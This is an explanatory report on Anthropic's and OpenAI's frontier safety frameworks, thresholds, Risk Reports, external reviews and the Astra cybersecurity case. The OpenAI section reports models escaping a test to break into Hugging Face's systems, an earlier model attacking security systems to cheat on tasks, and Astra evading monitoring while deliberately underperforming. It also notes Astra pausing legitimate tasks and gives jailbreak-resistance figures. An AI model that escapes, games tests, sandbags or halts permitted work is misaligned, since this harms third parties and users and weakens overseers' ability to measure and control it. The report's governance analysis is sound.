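He is right that this part became narrower. A model that made an expert team much faster but could not replace its leading specialist could have met the April wording and might not meet the current one. The threshold became broader in another respect, because a weapon no longer has to threaten far more harm than COVID-19, so whether it is stricter overall depends on the model. The new wording is also more specific about who the attackers are and whom the model would have to replace, which should make the threshold easier to test.

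The planned response changed more clearly. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a model able to help expert teams would need ASL-4 protection for both its use and its weights. It now promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Anthropic still recommends that the industry as a whole adopt safeguards that could withstand well-funded and well-staffed attackers, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

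Anthropic has since judged that some models meet the lower threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a digest of its documentation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the non-novel threshold, and that Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, met the non-novel threshold but not the novel one, and applied protections for both.

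That article also argues that because these abilities are hard to measure, companies are biased towards deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and it suggests adding intermediate warning levels. As with Opus 4, Anthropic applied its safeguards without requiring a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, which makes a wrong verdict less dangerous.

Anthropic kept the same position in August 2026, in one of the Risk Reports it now publishes on its models. According to a summary on Webull, an investment platform, the company did not conclude that its models could replace the scarce experts. It rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, but with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons.

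Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse of its models among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and in that case someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. The report covers only a selection of the cases that Anthropic caught.

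### Eleven months without filters for contractors

The August report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers so that it can improve the models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological weapons filters did not run on these conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap therefore began when Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3.

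About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and the records that would have alerted reviewers to suspicious conversations. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers covered by its non-novel threshold.

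Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax the filters for trusted people, but version 2.2 required other controls that gave equal assurance, and suggested vetting, monitoring and keeping records. The contractor arrangement was weak on all of these. Anthropic had gone further in the original policy, promising automated detection and at least 30 days of records for all internal use of ASL-3 models.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. According to Constantin, 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's defences, and 62 came from neither.

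Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. The review is reassuring about obvious attempts at misuse because it covered all the messages and left few unexplained. Skilled attackers could more easily have escaped notice, since Anthropic says elsewhere that they know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic also acknowledged that the failure raised concerns about similar gaps elsewhere in its systems.

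## Anthropic's AI research threshold and the end of its unilateral commitment

Anthropic's safety framework has another threshold, for models that speed up AI research. A developer with such a model could produce more capable models faster than anyone can test them, and dangers such as biological misuse could grow just as quickly. Anthropic has rewritten this threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. In February 2026 the company withdrew its promise to halt development if its safeguards were not ready, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold.

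### The work of an entry-level researcher

In the 2024 version, a model could cross the threshold by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into two levels, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the faster growth in compute. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to present an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

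This threshold described a job, but Anthropic's tests consisted of tasks. A model that failed the tasks clearly could not do the job, so the tests could show that a model was safe. They stopped being useful once models did well on them, because a model that passed might still be unable to do the job. According to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further gains.

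Anthropic also surveyed its staff. According to the same thread, the heaviest users' median estimate was that the model made them twice as productive, and their average estimate was more than three times. The forum user wunan did not believe this, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. If the staff did too, the survey made the model look closer to the threshold than it was. But staff who misjudge their own speed may also misjudge whether a model could replace a colleague, so the survey was poor evidence that the model had reached the threshold or that it had not.

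When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it "knew future models would be close" to its AI research threshold, according to a company statement quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). It therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model, and published the one for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026.

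METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the broader Risk Report that Anthropic published later that month and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. For its review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR then had the same difficulty with its own tests. In June it gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities from these results. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and had seen the model choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model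 capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean it would pause if necessary, whatever its rivals did.

The commitment always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version contained a much wider exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause about competitors. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic nevertheless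 gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct that impression.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what other companies do, differ from its recommendations for the whole industry as follows.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
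|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse by outsiders | Carry out ambitious research projects on security | Show that even users backed by leading states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Misuse by insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Show that even the most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could not do so |
| The model's own behaviour | Assess its alignment systematically and publish the findings | Show that it has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

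Anthropic's own plan mostly lists activities, while the recommendations describe results. The company could complete every item in the middle column and still have a model that an intelligence service could steal. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but gave up a promise about stronger safeguards for later models.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each company would be safer if all were careful but falls behind if it is careful alone. Its reasoning, given in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the announcement of version 3.0, has five premises.

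1. The risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer paused and the others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful of them would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others.
4. No company can provide some of the strongest safeguards alone.
5. Governments are not yet making every developer adopt them.

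Anthropic concludes that pausing unilaterally could leave the world less safe. It therefore commits only to what it can do alone, and argues publicly for the measures that it cannot carry out alone.

The first premise is true of the race as a whole, but a single company's model can also be dangerous by itself. If criminals stole a model from Anthropic, weak safeguards at rival companies would not make the theft less harmful. The second premise depends on the assumption that a pause would not change what rivals do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and might have prompted the joint action Anthropic wants.

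The third premise is plausible, but staying near the front also has a drawback. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's strategy by arguing that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices. He also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "accelerates the field". How much would be lost by pausing therefore depends on whether Anthropic's influence on safety outweighs its contribution to the race, which nobody has measured.

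Anthropic has better evidence for its fourth premise. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for model weights, and says the highest, Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies, so Anthropic could not credibly promise to reach it alone. But Anthropic also moved Level 4, which would protect against theft by states, into its recommendations for the industry, and RAND's assessment of Level 5 does not show that Level 4 is out of reach.

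On the fifth premise, Williams and Freund argued that a company with this view of the problem should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed legal duties for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The proposal partly answers the criticism, but it came four months after the promise ended.

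Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It withdrew its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Announcing the change early was more honest than breaking the promise under pressure, but it meant Anthropic never tested whether a pause would have influenced other companies or governments.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

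Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, says its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund summarise a second argument he defends, about incentives. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could mean expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had a reason to conclude that its models had not crossed it. A company in that position may give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

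This argument does not depend on guesses about rivals. It also fits the entry-level threshold, where the evidence was so ambiguous that the company's judgement decided the matter. However, it would count against any threshold with burdensome consequences. Anthropic reduced the temptation to deny that a threshold had been crossed by reducing the consequences of crossing it.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to favour it on balance. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new model added little risk. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own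 promises. They would have liked the policy to guarantee minimum spending on Anthropic's safety goals, or to require the board to approve the release of especially capable models.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical. It describes the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and finds little in it that would bind Anthropic in practice.

He is mostly right, although Anthropic did keep two conditional promises to delay. It will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor close behind has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither condition is likely to be met while several companies compete closely and keep their best models secret. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic added that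 it might consider pausing in other circumstances.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document meant to put public pressure on Anthropic. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals and target dates, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its public models and its riskier internal ones. It must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry, and why the benefits of continuing justify the risk.

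Anthropic has kept some of its roadmap dates and moved others. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The goal was to match the combined findings of all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for reporting jailbreaks. In May, the company had postponed the first phase of its ambitious security research, which is one of its main pledges for the AI research threshold. It moved the date from May 15 to September 30 because it thought other security work would do more good.

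The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. At least 200 employees receive the full text. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, but Constantin reported in August that it had not done so.

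### From one researcher to a doubling of progress

Version 3.0 replaced both AI research levels with one threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic had previously used this definition for the higher level, AI R&D-5. The change therefore removed the lower level when Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below that level. Anthropic did note that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might be sensible.

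The wording changed again in April and in July. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company can meet the threshold in either of these ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

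For the doubling, Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would have expected without AI's help and the fastest rate it has seen without it over at least three generations of models. A footnote gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power triples and training becomes three times as efficient. Together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

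normal rate: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81

The gains multiply, so the answer is 81 rather than 18. Effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months at the normal rate and about every 1.9 months at the doubled rate.

The example also shows why Anthropic distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of its researchers' productivity. If computing power still only tripled in a year, an 81-fold gain would require training to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. AI that helped researchers but could not speed up the construction of data centres would therefore have to triple the pace of efficiency gains.

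The July change excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If ordinary progress fell to a threefold gain a year and AI tools restored it to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But progress would be no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing speed. The reasoning is sound, but the threshold now depends on estimating how fast research would have gone without AI, and no test of a model can measure that.

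### The August 2026 report

The July wording took effect on July 8, a week before the assessment date used in the August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models did not meet the new threshold. Webull reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its clearest tests had begun to saturate.

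In the report, Anthropic also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release it but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because it revealed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

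Anthropic was less certain about the pace of research in the private version than in the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that is a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2, a difference far too small to measure. The public statement that the factor was below 2 was therefore accurate but misleadingly definite. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

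### METR's reviews

METR published its first review of the August report on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

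The terms of the review were poor, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of it. Anthropic's policy would let a formal reviewer publish anything that was not confidential, but those rules did not yet apply because the company had not judged any model to have crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. It allowed serious criticism to appear, which is a good sign for the new arrangement, but the policy does not require the company to do anything in response to a critical review.

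METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

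The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the policy's example, that interval corresponds to yearly gains of 27-fold to about 470-fold. Other analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would easily meet the requirement that automation account for a substantial part.

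METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. That reason is plausible, since a rival would value details of how to speed up AI research, but it also means that secrecy is likely to be greatest where this threshold most needs outside scrutiny.

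### Meeting the threshold by forecast

Anthropic announced the crossing in a prospectus for its planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

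One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the judgement was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It also makes sense to decide on a forecast when benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how fast it expected progress to become, or by when.

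This episode gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed even though the evidence was uncertain, and it would have had more reason to avoid doing so if the declaration could have forced a pause. Its legal duty not to mislead investors may also explain its candour, particularly as METR had published its findings five days earlier.

It is unclear how much the declaration requires. Anthropic's plans for the threshold now apply, but outside review is compulsory only for reports on a model that the company has concluded crosses it. In the November 10 prospectus, Anthropic dropped an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it based its decision on future models. A strict reading of the review rule would therefore let Anthropic meet the threshold without triggering a review. The promise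 to delay if it has a clear lead also covers models it "will imminently develop", but still requires clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. In the same month, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the industry needed to slow down. He proposed laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and place independent evaluators inside AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last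 updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026.

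## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and the Astra model

In August 2026, three months before Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, OpenAI announced that its Astra model might have reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards for it. The company paused part of the work, confirmed on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold, and released the model two days later.

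### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of danger with no close precedent. The policy concerns only harm about as large as a catastrophe in Anthropic's first policy, though OpenAI counts thousands of grave injuries as well as thousands of deaths.

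The two levels also differ in when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI can develop a High model under strong security and add protection against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even inside the company, because an insider could misuse it or it could act against its instructions.

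| Level | What the model can do in cybersecurity | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model during development; add safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Have safeguards during development; "halt further development" until it has specified what they must achieve |

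A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, an exploit is a method of using a flaw, and a hardened system is one with extra defences. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI gave no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", so someone has to judge whether a model qualifies.

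That judgement starts with automated tests, some of which have a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, including tests by outsiders, before it recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision with oversight from a board committee and, as at Anthropic, doesn't need the agreement of anyone outside the company.

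OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still meet it.

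### Two earlier crossings

OpenAI had dealt with the lower threshold, High, twice before Astra. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing. It began treating models as High in biology that same year and still does so partly as a precaution. Astra scored above the warning mark on three of four biology tests, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI says laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

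In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its new models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden text. By November, a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76%. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

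This gave OpenAI about two months' notice before a model reached High. Six months then passed between its first High model and the first one that might be Critical. By the time OpenAI tested Astra, it had retired the capture-the-flag exercise because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

### From the first finding to the release

OpenAI was already dealing with a serious accident when it tested Astra. In July 2026, other OpenAI models escaped while the company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring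 the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

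On August 18, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. A significant part of the work on Astra remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems, and they were moving safety research first. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

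OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and said the company's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced that it could not rule out Critical.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

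OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the test results and compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the last two tests in this table.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Break into 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
| Work out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
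| Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| Complete 10 long attack scenarios at least once | 9 | 6 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated because Astra's training data included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

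The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the host computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

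These tests fit the definition in that Astra did the technical work without help, but a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" critical systems. In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-day flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that would let a stranger read and change data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

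The published evidence falls somewhat short of the first route to Critical, read strictly. OpenAI weighed the results together, as its framework allows, and decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. That was probably the right decision, because Astra had already beaten two of the better-defended products in everyday use. OpenAI also treats its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since an attacker might have more time or better tools. But the wording is loose enough that a company with more to lose could have reached the opposite decision from Irregular's results.

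### What the threshold caused and what the accident caused

The accident and the finding came within weeks of each other, so it is easy to mistake OpenAI's responses to the accident for effects of the threshold. The table sorts the company's main measures by what prompted them, as far as its own statements allow.

| Measure | Prompted by |
|---|---|
| Immediate stop to research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The accident |
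| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mainly the accident |
| Pause of Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | The Critical finding |
| Monitoring of all Astra work that uses tools, beyond training and tests | The Critical finding |
| Hold on the largest training run until August 28 | Probably both |
| Later release, with limited access to advanced hacking abilities | The Critical finding |

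OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ in emphasis. In August, it named both the accident and the finding as reasons for slowing down. Fortune reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article presents the pause alongside the framework's commitment to stop at Critical. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. The system card gives the same order of events, with strict controls after the accident and further controls once Astra looked Critical.

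The September account is more specific, so the best-known pause was probably a response to the accident. The threshold itself stopped only the least secure part of the work on Astra, extended monitoring to the rest, and delayed the release.

The accident may also have made OpenAI take the threshold more seriously. The case for safeguards during development was theoretical when OpenAI wrote it in 2025. By August 2026, the company's own models had broken into another company's systems from inside a test, and these were not the models it suspected of being Critical. Nobody can tell how strictly OpenAI would have applied the rule without the accident.

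### Safeguards on the released model

OpenAI planned for two dangers: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra causing harm without anyone asking it to. To counter the first, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky.

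Refusals alone would not stop a determined attacker. At 91.5%, someone who tried ten different jailbreaks would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model, if each attempt were independent:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

OpenAI therefore adds filters and monitoring that work separately from the model, and can investigate and ban users afterwards. It also restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

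OpenAI relies first on training Astra to stay within its instructions to guard against the second danger. After the accident, it built a test that gave a model very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI revised the system card six days after release to stress that the lack of failures in these tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

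Automated monitoring, which can stop a task while it is running, is the second line of defence, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, it could escape detection. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, though it did not test whether the model could do so. OpenAI has mostly seen evasion when it asked the model to evade. Even so, a model that can hide deliberate poor performance could make future capability tests misleading, and those tests are used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

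The safeguards also require extra computing power, and OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the amount used by the work being monitored. Astra may also pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that limiting Astra's cyber abilities will also hinder some agencies and businesses that are trying to fix their own weaknesses. This burden on defenders is a reason to widen access gradually, as OpenAI plans to do, but each new group of trusted users adds accounts that an attacker could take over.

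### The framework OpenAI promised to rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. The 2025 version describes in some detail the safeguards a High model needs, with examples in an appendix, but sets no comparable standard for a Critical model. OpenAI had to work out that standard in August 2026, when Astra was nearly ready.

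OpenAI promised on August 18 to "evolve" the framework to bring together its new safeguards for training and release. Constantin describes this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fits the models OpenAI is building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposes requiring developers to set out structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working on a framework to make this a rule. A November statement describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

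None of these is a new version of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had not published one by early December 2026. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. It explains how the company's practices fit the new laws in California and Europe, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. OpenAI has kept using the old levels. According to a headline in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement in November. Both that model and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were Critical in cybersecurity. The Critical designation, unprecedented in September, thus covered two more models by mid-November, although there was still no published standard for Critical safeguards.

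Critics also asked who was left to apply the framework. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, as part of streamlining before a share sale. OpenAI denied this on August 18, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

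The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both say that senior staff in different teams each handle one kind of risk. They differ on whether that still amounts to a preparedness team. The formal procedure is unchanged, with the Safety Advisory Group reviewing the evidence and the company's leaders deciding. Specialists may also be better at judging risks in their own subject. The drawback is that risks can combine, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing when they do. According to the framework, a model with strong hacking skills could get around the safeguards that OpenAI depends on in every other area.

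### GPT-6.1 and the alignment standard

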